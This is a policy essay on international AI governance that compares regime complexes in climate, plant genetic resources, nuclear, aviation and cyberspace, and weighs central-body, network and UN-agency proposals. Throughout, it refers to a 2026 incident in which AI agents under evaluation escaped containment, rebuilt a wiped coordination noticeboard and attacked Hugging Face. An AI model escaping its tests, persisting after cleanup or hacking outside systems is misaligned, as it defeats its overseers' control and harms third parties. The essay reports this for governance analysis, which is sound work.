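Other authorities became involved, but none was in charge. OpenAI said it had been in contact with law enforcement, 15 US states told it to preserve documents, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, carries a warning that its contents are not the official views of the OECD or its members. It does not require any of them to respond, and the September brief from the UN's scientific panel did not require anyone to respond either.

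### How well does the invented case match?

The real incidents confirm that definitions matter, but the phrase that caused trouble was "placed on the market", not a compute threshold. An inspectorate that counted chips would not have helped, because the chips were in the right place and the evaluations were legal. Certification before sale would have missed OpenAI's main model, since the company never intended to release it. All three parts could have been fully operating that summer and still nobody would have been responsible for the test.

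Confidentiality also limited what outsiders could learn. Anthropic planned to release one edited transcript and held back the rest to protect the affected organisations. It was arranging for METR, an independent AI evaluator, to see all the transcripts. METR and Redwood Research had published an investigation of OpenAI's agents by the end of August, so a trusted outsider can sometimes examine secrets without making them public.

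In the invented case, the scientific panel was the slowest of the three bodies, but the UN's panel assessed the real incidents within about two months. By early December, the Commission had spent more than four months on the matter without opening a formal case. Some of that delay was unavoidable, because the Commission's powers began only 12 days after OpenAI's disclosure and a legal inquiry needs firmer evidence than a brief does.

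Detection worked much as the reliability model suggests. OpenAI's own staff failed to stop the agents in May and June, but Hugging Face caught them in July. OpenAI's disclosure then led Anthropic to search its own records, and the two organisations Anthropic managed to contact had noticed nothing. But these discoveries became public because companies chose to publish them. As Küsters points out, almost everything known about the attack on Hugging Face depends on companies' willingness to do so. Inspectors, regulators and scientists would all lose the same source of information if companies became less willing, perhaps because an investigation had punished those that spoke up.

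The invented case misses the gap inside OpenAI. The team that saw agents reach the internet in late May did not make the significance of this clear to the people who handled a system failure in early July. Those people repaired the damage, unknowingly wiped out the agents' noticeboard and restarted the evaluations. The agents rebuilt the noticeboard by 8 July and reached Hugging Face within days. Both groups worked under the same leadership, and no confidentiality rule or treaty prevented them from sharing information.

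## What have regime complexes achieved in other fields and in AI so far?

Overlapping institutions have worked best where each had a different job or most deferred to one of them, and worst where several did the same job and governments or companies could pick the least demanding one. Several of AI's international bodies also do the same job, although some have begun to use one another's work.

### How governments fought over seeds

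Raustiala and Victor traced the five regimes for plant genetic resources over several decades. In 1983 developing countries used their dominance of the UN Food and Agriculture Organization to declare that all such resources, including varieties that companies had bred, belonged to humanity in common. The United States and, to a lesser extent, the European Union preferred trade negotiations, where they could offer access to their markets in exchange for stronger patents. Developing countries then used the biodiversity convention talks to demand a share of the profits.

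Governments sometimes deliberately wrote rules that clashed with rules elsewhere to force a new negotiation. Raustiala and Victor call this "strategic inconsistency". Even one government could take two positions, because its environment ministry dealt with the biodiversity convention and its trade ministry with the WTO.

The conflict eventually led to a settlement. FAO members reinterpreted their declaration in 1989 and again in 1991. When the biodiversity and trade agreements made the contradictions obvious, FAO members negotiated a new seed treaty, almost 20 years after the original declaration. The treaty gives plant breeders easier access to public seed collections, but it has raised much less money for developing countries than those countries hoped.

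Negotiators also reached different kinds of agreement in narrow and broad forums. At the FAO, they could wait until the main parties agreed and then write rules to match. In the trade round, they had a deadline and could not let a dispute over seeds hold up everything else, so they settled on vague wording that let countries protect plant varieties either with patents or with an "effective" system of their own. Governments that put AI into a large package with a deadline might postpone the hardest questions in the same way. However, this is one unusually intricate case, which Raustiala and Victor used to explore their ideas rather than test them.

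### Why a loose complex might suit the climate

The best-known argument in favour of regime complexes comes from climate policy. Keohane and Victor (2011), in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, argued that a set of loosely connected institutions could do better than any comprehensive treaty governments would actually accept. This was true only if the set met certain criteria, of which there are six:

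- **Coherence:** the parts are compatible and reinforce one another.
- **Accountability:** governments and the public can hold participants to a standard and penalise them for missing it.
- **Determinacy:** people can tell what the rules require, so companies can plan long investments.
- **Sustainability:** only a large shock would destroy the arrangement.
- **Epistemic quality:** the rules fit the scientific evidence, and participants can revise them.
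- **Fairness:** roughly, the benefits are widely shared and the rules do not discriminate against countries that are willing to cooperate.

Keohane and Victor's 2010 draft of *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* listed "effectiveness" instead of fairness among its six criteria, and gave the climate institutions of 1997–2008 low marks on all six. The most important of these institutions was the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 treaty that set binding emission targets only for industrialised countries and that the United States never ratified.

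Keohane and Victor expected a loose regime complex to adapt better than one treaty for two reasons. Countries can sign different agreements and move at different speeds, so a reluctant government can't hold up the others. When nobody knows which policy will work, several institutions can each try a different one.

Kyoto shows what can go wrong when one institution has a monopoly. Its Clean Development Mechanism let rich countries meet part of their targets by paying for emission cuts in poorer ones. According to studies that Keohane and Victor cite, perhaps two-thirds or more of the resulting credits did not represent real cuts. Reformers struggled to fix the mechanism within the UN process, where many participants wanted more credits instead of better ones. Kazakhstan tried for over a decade to join the countries with targets so it could trade emissions, but the treaty's procedures kept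 it out.

Some later events support the argument for a loose complex. In 2016 the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, which do little harm to the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. They used an ozone treaty whose procedures worked well to deal with part of the climate problem, an option Keohane and Victor had noted. The 2015 Paris Agreement lets each country set its own target, which is closer to the flexible approach Keohane and Victor described than to the Kyoto Protocol.

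The record on carbon credits is less encouraging. Keohane and Victor hoped that competition between several sets of rules would improve the quality of credits. Private certifiers have competed for years, but the political scientist Tyler Pratt found that the certifiers had done little to change behaviour. Keohane and Victor also wanted buyers to be liable for bad credits, so this isn't quite a fair test of their proposal.

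Even Keohane and Victor saw little reason to expect that the climate complex would cut emissions fast enough to limit warming to 2°C. Their main claim is also hard to test because it compares existing institutions with a treaty that no country signed.

### When do overlapping institutions cooperate?

In *Hierarchy and Differentiation in International Regime Complexes*, Henning and Pratt (2020) try to explain why some complexes do better than others. They look at whether some institutions accept the authority of others and whether the institutions do different jobs. Their definition of a regime complex therefore includes sets of institutions with a clear leader, which Alter and Raustiala would exclude.

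Forum shopping is easiest when institutions do the same job and none defers to another, as happened with plant genetic resources. It is harder in financial regulation, where separate bodies deal with banks, securities and accounting under the loose leadership of the Financial Stability Board. Emerging economies have complained about their lack of influence there but have not promoted alternatives.

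In a 2018 study, Pratt used more than 2,000 policy documents from organisations that work on counterterrorism, intellectual property and election monitoring to measure how often institutions defer to one another. The UN Security Council, for example, accepted the counterterrorism rules of the Financial Action Task Force instead of writing its own. Statistical tests suggested that organisations deferred partly to pool resources and partly to increase the influence of organisations with powerful members. Organisations that deferred to each other were also more likely to concentrate on separate problems, but the direction of cause is uncertain because organisations may find it easier to defer when they already do different work.

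Election monitoring suggests that institutions can limit forum shopping without a leader. Governments can invite the observers they expect to be lenient, but Pratt found that differences between monitoring organisations limited this tactic. One plausible reason is that inviting only monitors known to be lenient looks suspicious when others are known to be strict.

Peacekeeping is another favourable case. Thirteen regional organisations and many smaller ones work in the same field as the UN. They sometimes quarrel with it, but the disputes stay limited because they rely on its resources and usually want its legal approval.

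Case studies of eight regime complexes mostly match Henning and Pratt's theory. The exception was the euro crisis, in which several lenders overlapped and none had authority over the others. Borrowing countries still changed their policies more than the theory predicted, apparently because governments made the lenders work together. Eight cases chosen by researchers who shared a framework are modest evidence, but the exception suggests that governments can make up for the lack of a lead institution if they want a result badly enough.

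### How the climate treaty handed aviation to ICAO

Kyoto's negotiators could not agree which country was responsible for an international flight's emissions. The emissions from a Paris to Tokyo flight might count towards France, Japan or the airline's home country. The negotiators left international flights out of the national targets and told industrialised countries to limit or reduce these emissions by working through ICAO.

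ICAO's members endorsed the idea of emissions trading in 2001 but decided in 2004 not to create a global trading system of their own. One obstacle was that the climate convention expects rich countries to do more than poor ones, whereas aviation law emphasises equal treatment of airlines. A rule for rich countries' airlines alone would have given their competitors on the same routes an advantage, while a rule for all airlines would have imposed a duty on developing countries that the Kyoto Protocol had spared them. The protocol had also given ICAO no target, deadline or penalty for doing nothing.

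The EU lost patience and in 2008 passed a law that would bring flights to and from European airports into its own emissions trading system from 2012, including the part of each flight outside European airspace. US airlines challenged the law, but the EU's highest court upheld it in December 2011. China and India told their airlines not to comply, and the US Congress passed a law that let the government forbid American airlines from taking part.

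In November 2012 the EU suspended the rule for intercontinental flights to give ICAO more time. The following year, ICAO's members promised to develop a global scheme. They adopted the Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation (CORSIA) in October 2016, almost 19 years after Kyoto.

The EU's threat probably helped, because ICAO's members made more progress in the four years after the dispute peaked than in the previous 14. However, governments had also just concluded the Paris Agreement, and airlines preferred one global scheme to several national ones.

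Under CORSIA, airlines buy carbon credits to offset emissions above a baseline on routes between participating countries. Participation is voluntary until 2027, and China and India stayed out of the voluntary phases. The baseline was originally the average of emissions in 2019 and 2020. When the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, ICAO's council removed 2020 from the calculation for the pilot phase, because including it would have lowered the baseline and raised airlines' costs. Emissions then stayed below the 2019 level until that phase ended in 2023, so 26 years after Kyoto, no airline had had to offset any emissions under the scheme. International aviation emissions more than doubled between 1990 and 2019.

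Since 2024 the baseline has been 85% of the 2019 level. If emissions on the covered routes match 2019 levels, airlines must offset 15% of them. If emissions are 10% higher than in 2019, the share is (1.10 − 0.85) ÷ 1.10, or about 23%. A passenger on a long flight might account for a tonne of carbon dioxide. If the airline must offset 15% of that at $20 a credit, it would pay $3 for the passenger, which is unlikely to change how anyone travels. The benefit of the credits also depends on how much the projects behind them reduce emissions.

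Airlines have until January 2028 to hand in their CORSIA credits for 2024–2026, so it is too early to judge the scheme fully. It has at least produced better data, because airlines have had to monitor their international emissions since 2019, even on routes where they owe no credits.

The NPT's handover to the IAEA was much more specific than that of the Kyoto Protocol, which named an institution without specifying what it had to deliver. The NPT required its original members to start negotiating safeguards agreements within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force, and to bring the agreements into force within 18 months of starting negotiations. Many governments missed these deadlines, but they knew what kind of agreement they had to reach and with whom.

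### Is the nuclear regime a single precedent?

The NPT is only one part of the nuclear order, though people often use "the nuclear order" as shorthand for it, as The Loop's *The many moving pieces of nuclear order* observes. The IAEA conducts inspections, the Security Council can impose sanctions, and two groups of suppliers restrict exports. The Zangger Committee has interpreted the treaty's export rule since the early 1970s. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, formed after India tested a nuclear device in 1974, has controls that go further. Europe's nuclear agency, Euratom, and a joint agency of Brazil and Argentina each run their own inspections alongside the IAEA's. *Nuclear regime complex and state relations in nuclear ordering* counts 35 agreements with more than 200 participants.

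These institutions do not always support one another, and a decision that helps in one regime complex can do damage in another. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group allowed its members to sell reactors and fuel to India, which had never joined the NPT and kept its nuclear weapons, even though access to civilian technology was supposed to be the reward for giving them up. The deal was also part of the climate complex, since Keohane and Victor expected it to greatly slow the growth of India's emissions.

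Frustrated by slow progress on disarmament, 122 governments also voted in 2017 to adopt a rival treaty banning nuclear weapons altogether. It came into force in 2021, and no state with nuclear weapons has joined.

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2023), in *The instability of the nuclear nonproliferation regime complex*, argues that changes of this kind can be self-reinforcing. The early agreements centred on the NPT, dealt with separate problems and had consistent rules. Dissatisfied governments later moved issues to other institutions or founded new ones. This made the rules less consistent and governments less willing to adjust their policies, which gave others more reason to turn to other institutions. *Reflections on complexity, nuclear ordering and disordering over time* gives a similar chronology, with intensive treaty-making from the early 1960s to the mid-1990s and a tendency towards disorder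 since then.

A proposal for "an IAEA for AI" copies one part of a patchwork, and the IAEA owes much of its usefulness to the other parts, so it is misleading to contrast a single precedent with a patchwork. It is more helpful to distinguish regime complexes that have a widely accepted core from those that don't. The core of the nuclear complex was the NPT, which gave the nuclear institutions a common purpose and had the support of both superpowers for decades.

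This history supports combined designs less than it may seem to. It shows that separate institutions can work together around a treaty that almost every country has joined. AI has no such treaty, and the nuclear institutions have found it harder to work together even with one.

### Cyberspace, where there is hardly any core

In *The Regime Complex for Managing Global Cyber Activities*, Nye (2014) mapped about 20 groups of institutions and activities, ranging from UN committees and trade bodies to engineers' associations, intelligence alliances and the decisions of private companies. The map was deliberately incomplete. Nye then rated seven subjects. In the table below, "depth" means how coherent the rules are, and "breadth" means how many governments and others have accepted them. The "fabric" is tight where governments are in control and loose where private groups do much of the work.

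| Subject | Depth | Breadth | Fabric | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet addresses and technical standards | High | High | Loose | High |
| Crime | High | Medium | Mixed | Mixed |
| War and sabotage | Medium | Low | Tight | Low |
| Espionage | Low | Low | Mixed | Low |
| Privacy | Medium | Low | Mixed | Mixed |
| Control of content | Low | Low | Loose | Low |
| Human rights | Medium | Medium | Loose | Low |

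The internet's most successful rules are ones that governments play little part in writing. Engineers' groups set its technical standards, and a non-profit called ICANN coordinates its addresses. Almost everyone complies, because a network that ignored the standards would cut itself off. But governments want opposite things on censorship, and another forum would not change that.

AI seems to have fewer problems of the first kind. Developers gain from sharing some technical formats, but a company that ignores a safety standard can still sell its model and may save money.

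Nye also saw advantages in the loose connections between subjects. The United States and China could trade over the internet while they argued about human rights, and countries could cooperate against crime while they disagreed about the laws of war. A single treaty for all of cyberspace might have been counterproductive, because a dispute over one subject could have delayed agreement on the others. At a UN telecommunications conference in 2012, governments split 89 to 55 in a dispute that was really about the UN's role in running the internet, but the internet kept working because its standards did not depend on the vote.

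Since then, governments have both duplicated and merged their institutions. In 2018 the United States and Russia backed rival UN groups on how states should behave online. Both groups reached agreement in 2021, and in 2025 governments decided to replace the series of temporary groups with one permanent forum.

On cybercrime, by contrast, countries have negotiated a second convention that overlaps with the first. The Council of Europe's Budapest Convention had 42 parties when Nye wrote and now has about 80. Russia, which had always objected to it, promoted a UN convention instead. The General Assembly adopted the UN convention in December 2024, and more than 60 countries signed it the following October. It takes effect once 40 countries have ratified it. The new convention will bring in countries that had no say in the European one, but critics fear that authoritarian governments will prefer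 its weaker protections for human rights.

### How do AI's institutions measure up?

*The AI governance regime complex* (Geith, 2026) describes AI's international institutions as new, varied and partly overlapping. Geith's earlier paper, *The Birth of the AI Regime Complex*, tracks their development from 2015 to 2024 and notes that no central regulator has emerged.

*Global AI governance* (Roberts, Hine and colleagues, 2024) calls the current set of AI institutions a "weak" regime complex, because a few draw on each other's work but most operate separately. The paper mentions 17 bodies and processes, including UN talks on autonomous weapons, a study group of the BRICS countries and two industry-backed organisations. The Council of Europe's inventory lists far more, 166 initiatives, mainly because one organisation can launch many. Brookings' *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance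 landscape* describes newer attempts to track them.

Neither figure measures how much the institutions conflict. Roberts and colleagues see little need for UN negotiators on autonomous weapons to coordinate with the engineers who write risk-management standards for businesses. Overlap is more troublesome in technical standards. The ISO, IEC, IEEE and ITU all write standards for AI, so companies can choose whichever suit them best.

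The table applies Keohane and Victor's six criteria to AI. The ratings are rough judgements based on the evidence beside them.

| Criterion | Encouraging evidence | Discouraging evidence | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | The EU and the Council of Europe use definitions of AI close to the OECD's | Similar principles, but different rules and compute thresholds | Low, with some progress |
| Accountability | The European Commission can fine developers | Most international commitments carry no penalty | Low outside the EU |
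| Determinacy | A compute threshold is a number | Principles are vague, and lawyers dispute when the AI Act applies | Mixed |
| Sustainability | The AI Act is binding law | A US threshold lasted less than 15 months before the next president revoked it | Low |
| Epistemic quality | Two international panels assess the evidence about once a year | Neither has a right to examine unreleased models | Mixed |
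| Fairness | Every UN member can join the Global Dialogue | Many of the other bodies are small clubs of mostly rich countries | Mixed |

The shared definition of an AI system shows one institution deferring to another. The OECD revised its definition in November 2023, and the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights then used very similar ones. No treaty required this. A common definition was useful to all three institutions, and none of them had to give up a policy to adopt it.

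Agreement on principles has achieved less. All the G20 countries endorse fairness in AI, but Roberts and colleagues note that the EU has treated this as a reason to ban some uses of facial recognition, while China permits systems that recognise people's ethnicity. All 193 members of UNESCO adopted its recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, but when Roberts and colleagues wrote, fewer than a quarter had worked with UNESCO to put it into practice, and the others faced no penalty.

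Institutions that overlap can also merge or work together. The Global Partnership on AI, which 15 founding members set up in 2020, joined forces with the OECD in 2024. Later that year, government AI safety institutes from nine countries and the EU formed a network, and some of them have since tested models together. These are achievements, but none obliges a company to change a model.

So far, AI's institutions have been adaptable mainly in work that places no constraints on anyone. The UN's scientific panel, which can only advise, assessed the escaped agents much faster than the European Commission, which can impose penalties. Keohane and Victor expected flexibility to help governments make commitments as well as collect information, but there is little sign yet that it has helped them make commitments on AI.

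Roberts and colleagues still think strengthening the existing complex is more realistic than building a central institution. They cite climate policy, where governments turned to a more decentralised approach after the 2009 Copenhagen summit failed. They accept that AI involves more rivalry between states, but expect steady progress in several forums to build trust. They suggest that the OECD could supply expert guidance for now, perhaps with a G20 mandate so that countries outside the OECD would take it more seriously.

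The comparison with climate is weakest on timing. Governments spent 17 years on the climate convention and its offshoots before Copenhagen, and another six before the Paris Agreement. Aviation took almost 19 years to get a scheme, which then required nothing of airlines for its first three years. If AI's institutions improve at that pace, they may well become more coherent, but developers will have replaced several generations of frontier models by then.

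## Would one central body do better, or can many bodies be coordinated?

A central AI body could end disputes over which institution is responsible for an incident, but only among its member countries, and the US government has rejected global control of AI. Separate bodies can still coordinate their definitions, tests and incident reports, but the usual ways of doing this would not make the United States or China accept a limit it opposes.

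### What earlier institutions suggest

In 2018 Canada and France proposed an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence. The United States vetoed it at the G7 the following year, and negotiations moved to the OECD. Writing during those talks, Cihon and colleagues looked for lessons in the history of trade, environmental and health institutions, and weighed six considerations.

A central body can have more political power than several separate ones. The WTO became so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. The UN Environment Programme never had that kind of influence, because no environmental treaty has to defer to it, and disputes over jurisdiction followed. But Cihon and colleagues point out that the WTO, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund had American backing, so their influence may simply have come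 from American power, which an AI body opposed by Washington would lack.

A single body is also cheaper to run and easier to take part in. Countries have signed hundreds of environmental agreements, many with their own meetings, secretariats and reporting rules, which lawyers call "treaty congestion". Small countries and campaign groups suffer most because they cannot send people to every meeting. AI bodies also compete for the same few machine-learning experts.

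However, central institutions tend to be slow. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on tariff cuts of 26%. In the trade round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on cuts of 38%. The later round also covered services and intellectual property, so the number of countries explains only part of the delay. The Kyoto Protocol took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. On that timetable, if negotiations on an AI treaty started in January 2027, it would take effect in 2038.

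A central body may also be more vulnerable to lobbying, because lobbyists have only one organisation to win over. Cihon and colleagues cite undue corporate influence at the World Health Organization during the 2009 flu pandemic. Dividing authority among many bodies is an imperfect defence, since the richest companies and governments can afford to send representatives to all of them.

Negotiators usually have to choose between strict rules and wide membership. The drafters of the Paris Agreement relied on voluntary pledges partly so that a US president could join without asking the Senate. The United States has since left twice, so the drafters gave up strictness without securing lasting US membership. A central AI body would face the same choice, whereas separate agreements might let a major power join some and refuse others.

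Forum shopping can help or harm. Rich countries moved intellectual property from a UN trade and development forum to a specialised UN agency, and then to the WTO, over developing countries' protests. But campaigners against landmines changed forums after talks on conventional weapons disappointed them, and obtained a ban. A strong central body would make both kinds of move harder.

The evidence on policy coordination is also mixed. One organisation can prevent its departments from issuing contradictory rules, but separate institutions sometimes organise themselves. The 1947 trade agreement and many regional and sectoral ones came together in the WTO, but it took almost half a century, until the WTO opened in 1995.

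Cihon and colleagues conclude that a well-designed central body could be an improvement, but a bad one might be "a fate worse than fragmentation". An ineffective organisation can survive for decades and get in the way of better ones, and a public failure could discredit later attempts. Early choices also tend to last. Negotiators copied Kyoto's targets and timetables from the Montreal Protocol, whose negotiators had drawn on an air-pollution treaty. If governments had founded a central AI body in 2020, they would have written its mandate more than two years before ChatGPT's release.

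They therefore recommended watching the existing institutions first, to see whether their rules conflict, whether they cooperate and whether they fill gaps. The institutions left a serious gap in the summer of 2026, when AI agents escaped from tests and no international body had the job of responding.

### The case for a central institution

On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway published a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It lists 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission, including the leaders of Germany, Kenya and Singapore. Neither the United States nor China was among the first signatories. More than 30 countries had signed by mid-October.

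The leaders want companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

This institution would have a narrower job than most versions of an "IAEA for AI", which is an advantage if Cihon and colleagues are right that a central body needs a manageable mandate. National authorities could keep regulating companies. The institution would make someone responsible for calling governments together, which nobody was that summer. A threshold based on capability could also catch a model that became dangerous through retraining that used little compute, which a compute threshold would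 miss.

The appeal leaves open who would decide that a model had crossed a threshold. Developers usually know first, and they may disagree with outside evaluators about what a test shows. The governments would also have to decide what obligations they had to one another after they met.

Most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States and China, so the signatories could inspect few of the largest training runs. They have more influence as customers, because they could shut non-compliant companies out of valuable markets.

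In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) welcomes the leaders' appeal but wants every country to start licensing developers immediately and to exclude companies that fail basic safety requirements. Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict controls on AI. Countries would not need a new institution for this, and national licensing would be quicker than a treaty, though companies might face dozens of different tests and leave small markets.

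### The case for a network

In *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, Komaitis (2026) supports the appeal's demands for testing but has doubts about a new institution. He points out that the internet works without one organisation in charge.

Internet security developed in a similar way. In 1988 a self-copying program called the Morris worm disrupted much of the network, and the response was disorganised. A coordination centre opened in the United States, but it did not become a world authority. Other countries, companies and universities formed their own response teams, and in 1990 some of these teams founded FIRST, a forum for sharing what they learned.

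Komaitis wants the new AI safety institutes to work like those teams. A researcher in Nairobi may notice a risk in a local language that an evaluator in Silicon Valley would miss. People in London should be able to compare the researcher's results with their own. This would require common testing standards, accreditation for institutes and controlled access to models.

The weak point of a voluntary network is its access to AI models. In 1988 researchers at several universities could take the Morris worm apart because they had copies of it, but an AI institute can study a closed model only if the developer agrees or a government orders it to give access. Komaitis recognises that a few companies control the models and the expertise, but the network cannot compel them to share either, so it would need at least one member with legal powers like the European Commission's.

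Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, argue more broadly for a "network of networks". They think it is too early to consolidate AI governance because nobody knows which approach will work. Overlapping bodies can try different approaches, and if one body fails, others can carry on. This argument is stronger for detecting dangers than for enforcing rules, which may still depend on a single body.

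Kerry and colleagues also draw a warning from the internet, whose engineers had to add security and privacy protections after the network was in use. They add that a network's value grows roughly with the square of the number of its connection points. The number of links to maintain grows at about the same rate.

Some governments and companies have begun to build such a network. On 9 November 2026 nine governments, including Britain, France and Japan, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed a declaration in Paris. According to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), they will develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models and publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format. They also see value in a shared way of classifying incidents.

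*AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French safety group, thinks the declaration lacks enforcement power. The criticism seems fair. The signatories commit to information sharing, reporting and early warning, but the text contains no deadlines or penalties. They also only recognise the value of exploring "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Google and Meta did not sign.

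### The case for existing UN bodies

Nabil, in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, argues that an agency for all of AI would have to deal with problems that have little in common. Autonomous weapons are an arms control problem, facial recognition raises human rights questions, and poor countries' access to AI is a development problem. The UN already has bodies with experience in each field. Nabil would start AI projects inside them, mostly on voluntary standards and advice, and create a new body only if a particular problem required one.

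Governments struggle to agree even on narrow subjects. In late 2023, India, Russia and three other countries voted against the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, and China was one of eight that abstained, although the resolution was not binding. Nabil infers that countries would find it even harder to agree on a vaguely defined set of AI risks.

This plan suits general-purpose models poorly because they do not belong to any one field. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were not weapons, medical devices or telecommunications equipment, so no existing UN agency had a clear reason to take charge. Nabil also emphasised that experts disagreed about long-term AI risks. They still do, but the 2026 incidents make it harder to treat loss of control as too speculative for an institution to work on.

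### The case that a crisis has to come first

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) takes the bleaker view that rapid progress may become politically feasible only in a crisis, when the consequences of inaction are too great to ignore. The response to the Chernobyl disaster supports this. The reactor exploded in April 1986, and by September governments had adopted a convention that requires countries to notify others of nuclear accidents that could affect them.

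Governments could respond quickly to Chernobyl partly because the IAEA already existed and had published guidelines on reporting accidents the year before. The precedent therefore supports preparing for an AI incident more than waiting for one. Officials could draft an AI incident treaty, test inspection methods and decide who would host the talks before any government is ready to sign.

The escaped agents tested the theory on a small scale. Within four months of the attack on Hugging Face, governments produced the Finnish-Norwegian appeal, the Paris Declaration and an agreement between the United States and China to talk. None of these sets a binding limit. An incident that killed people might lead to one, but it might also lead rival governments to blame each other. If people could not shut down the AI responsible, a treaty signed five months later would be too late.

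### What the United States and China say about international controls

President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). He said the Justice Department would watch the technology closely. The same day, according to 정's *뉴욕 유엔 총회 첫날...AI 논의가 핵보다 뜨거웠다* (2026), António Guterres compared AI with nuclear weapons in the Cold War, when rivals accepted that they had to manage a shared danger. He proposed a multilateral framework with independent oversight.

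Trump has been more willing to deal with China directly. When Xi Jinping visited Washington later that week, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel to communicate about incidents (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026)). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their announcements, which are almost identical, except that the Americans call it a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and the Chinese call it an "AI" dialogue. Neither quoted passage mentions inspections or limits on training.

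Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The next day, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The two leaders left their dispute over AI chips and export controls unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

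China is more supportive of international institutions, particularly ones it helps to design. In July 2026 Xi announced a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Russia among the founders. The Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) described this as an attempt to secure influence over global rules. If the Finnish-Norwegian appeal also led to an institution, the world could have two "central" bodies with different members, which would be another regime complex.

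### Five ways to coordinate separate bodies

Governments that cannot yet agree on rules can start with a framework convention, a treaty that sets out shared aims and regular meetings. Members later add protocols with binding rules, and each country decides which protocols to join. Governments adopted the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer in March 1985. It required little beyond research and cooperation, but two and a half years later they adopted the Montreal Protocol under it.

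The method can stall if every member has a veto. The UN convention on conventional weapons has separate protocols for different weapons, and its members decide by consensus. They have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, but in September 2026 ministers at a forum in New York were still calling for treaty negotiations to begin.

A lead body can guide institutions it does not control. Each year the Financial Stability Board lists the banks whose failure would most endanger the world's financial system, using a method designed by the Basel Committee, a separate group of bank supervisors. National regulators then make the listed banks hold extra capital. An AI equivalent could list the models that every national regulator should examine. The United States and China both belong to the Financial Stability Board, so rivals can accept such leadership when they fear the same crisis.

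The UN Environment Programme had less success as a leader. For years, the Montreal Protocol encouraged companies to replace ozone-damaging chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are greenhouse gases. Governments did not agree to phase these down until 2016. The protocol was worsening climate change, which a separate treaty was meant to limit, and the programme had no authority to settle the conflict.

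Shared definitions and thresholds let one institution use another's results without translating them. Countries report greenhouse gases to the UN climate convention in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, using conversion rates from the IPCC. A tonne of methane currently counts as 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

A shared number can become outdated, though. For Kyoto's first targets, which ran until 2012, countries used a 1995 figure of 21 for methane, although the IPCC had raised its estimate to 23 in 2001 and 25 in 2007. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations, so a shared compute threshold would become outdated faster, and somebody would need the authority to revise it.

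With mutual recognition, one authority accepts another's approval instead of repeating all the tests. American and European aviation authorities do this for much of their certification work, which saves time for manufacturers and staff for regulators. But an authority that relies on another's work can repeat its mistakes. After the two 737 MAX crashes, the European agency carried out its own review of the design, and let the aircraft return to service two months after the US Federal Aviation Administration did.

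Finally, governments can require one body to respond to another's recommendations. When the US National Transportation Safety Board makes a recommendation to the Department of Transportation, the department must reply in writing within 90 days, saying whether it will adopt the recommendation and giving reasons if it refuses. This requirement does not ensure that recommendations are adopted. In 2000 the board recommended video recorders in airliner cockpits, and more than 20 years later the FAA still did not require them.

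The table shows how each device would help a compute inspectorate, certification offices and a scientific panel work together, and which problems it would leave unsolved.

| Device | Problem it could ease | Problem it would leave | If the United States and China disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework convention with protocols | No body has the job of responding | Data centres and companies in countries that stay out | Either can refuse to join a protocol |
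| Lead body | Each institution waits for another to act | Members can ignore its advice | Either can block it or support a rival |
| Shared definitions and thresholds | Inspectors and certifiers cannot match their records | Confidentiality rules may still keep the records apart | They can use the same terms and set different rules |
| Mutual recognition | Each country has to repeat the same tests | Models that customers change after approval | Neither is likely to trust the other's tests of a model with military uses |
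| Duty to respond | A warning reaches nobody who has to act | The recipient may lack the power to act | Either can reply and refuse |

Some of these devices depend on others. Mutual recognition is risky without shared test standards, and a duty to respond has little use if each side can decide that an event was not an "incident". Whichever devices governments choose, they need separate rules for confidentiality, since a common definition does not allow an inspector to show a company's records to a certification office.

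The US-China incident channel could combine shared definitions with a duty to respond, without either government having to accept a global authority. The two governments could list the events that each must report, such as an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country, and promise to answer a message within a day. Without that promise, the channel may fail when they need it. In February 2023, after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary.
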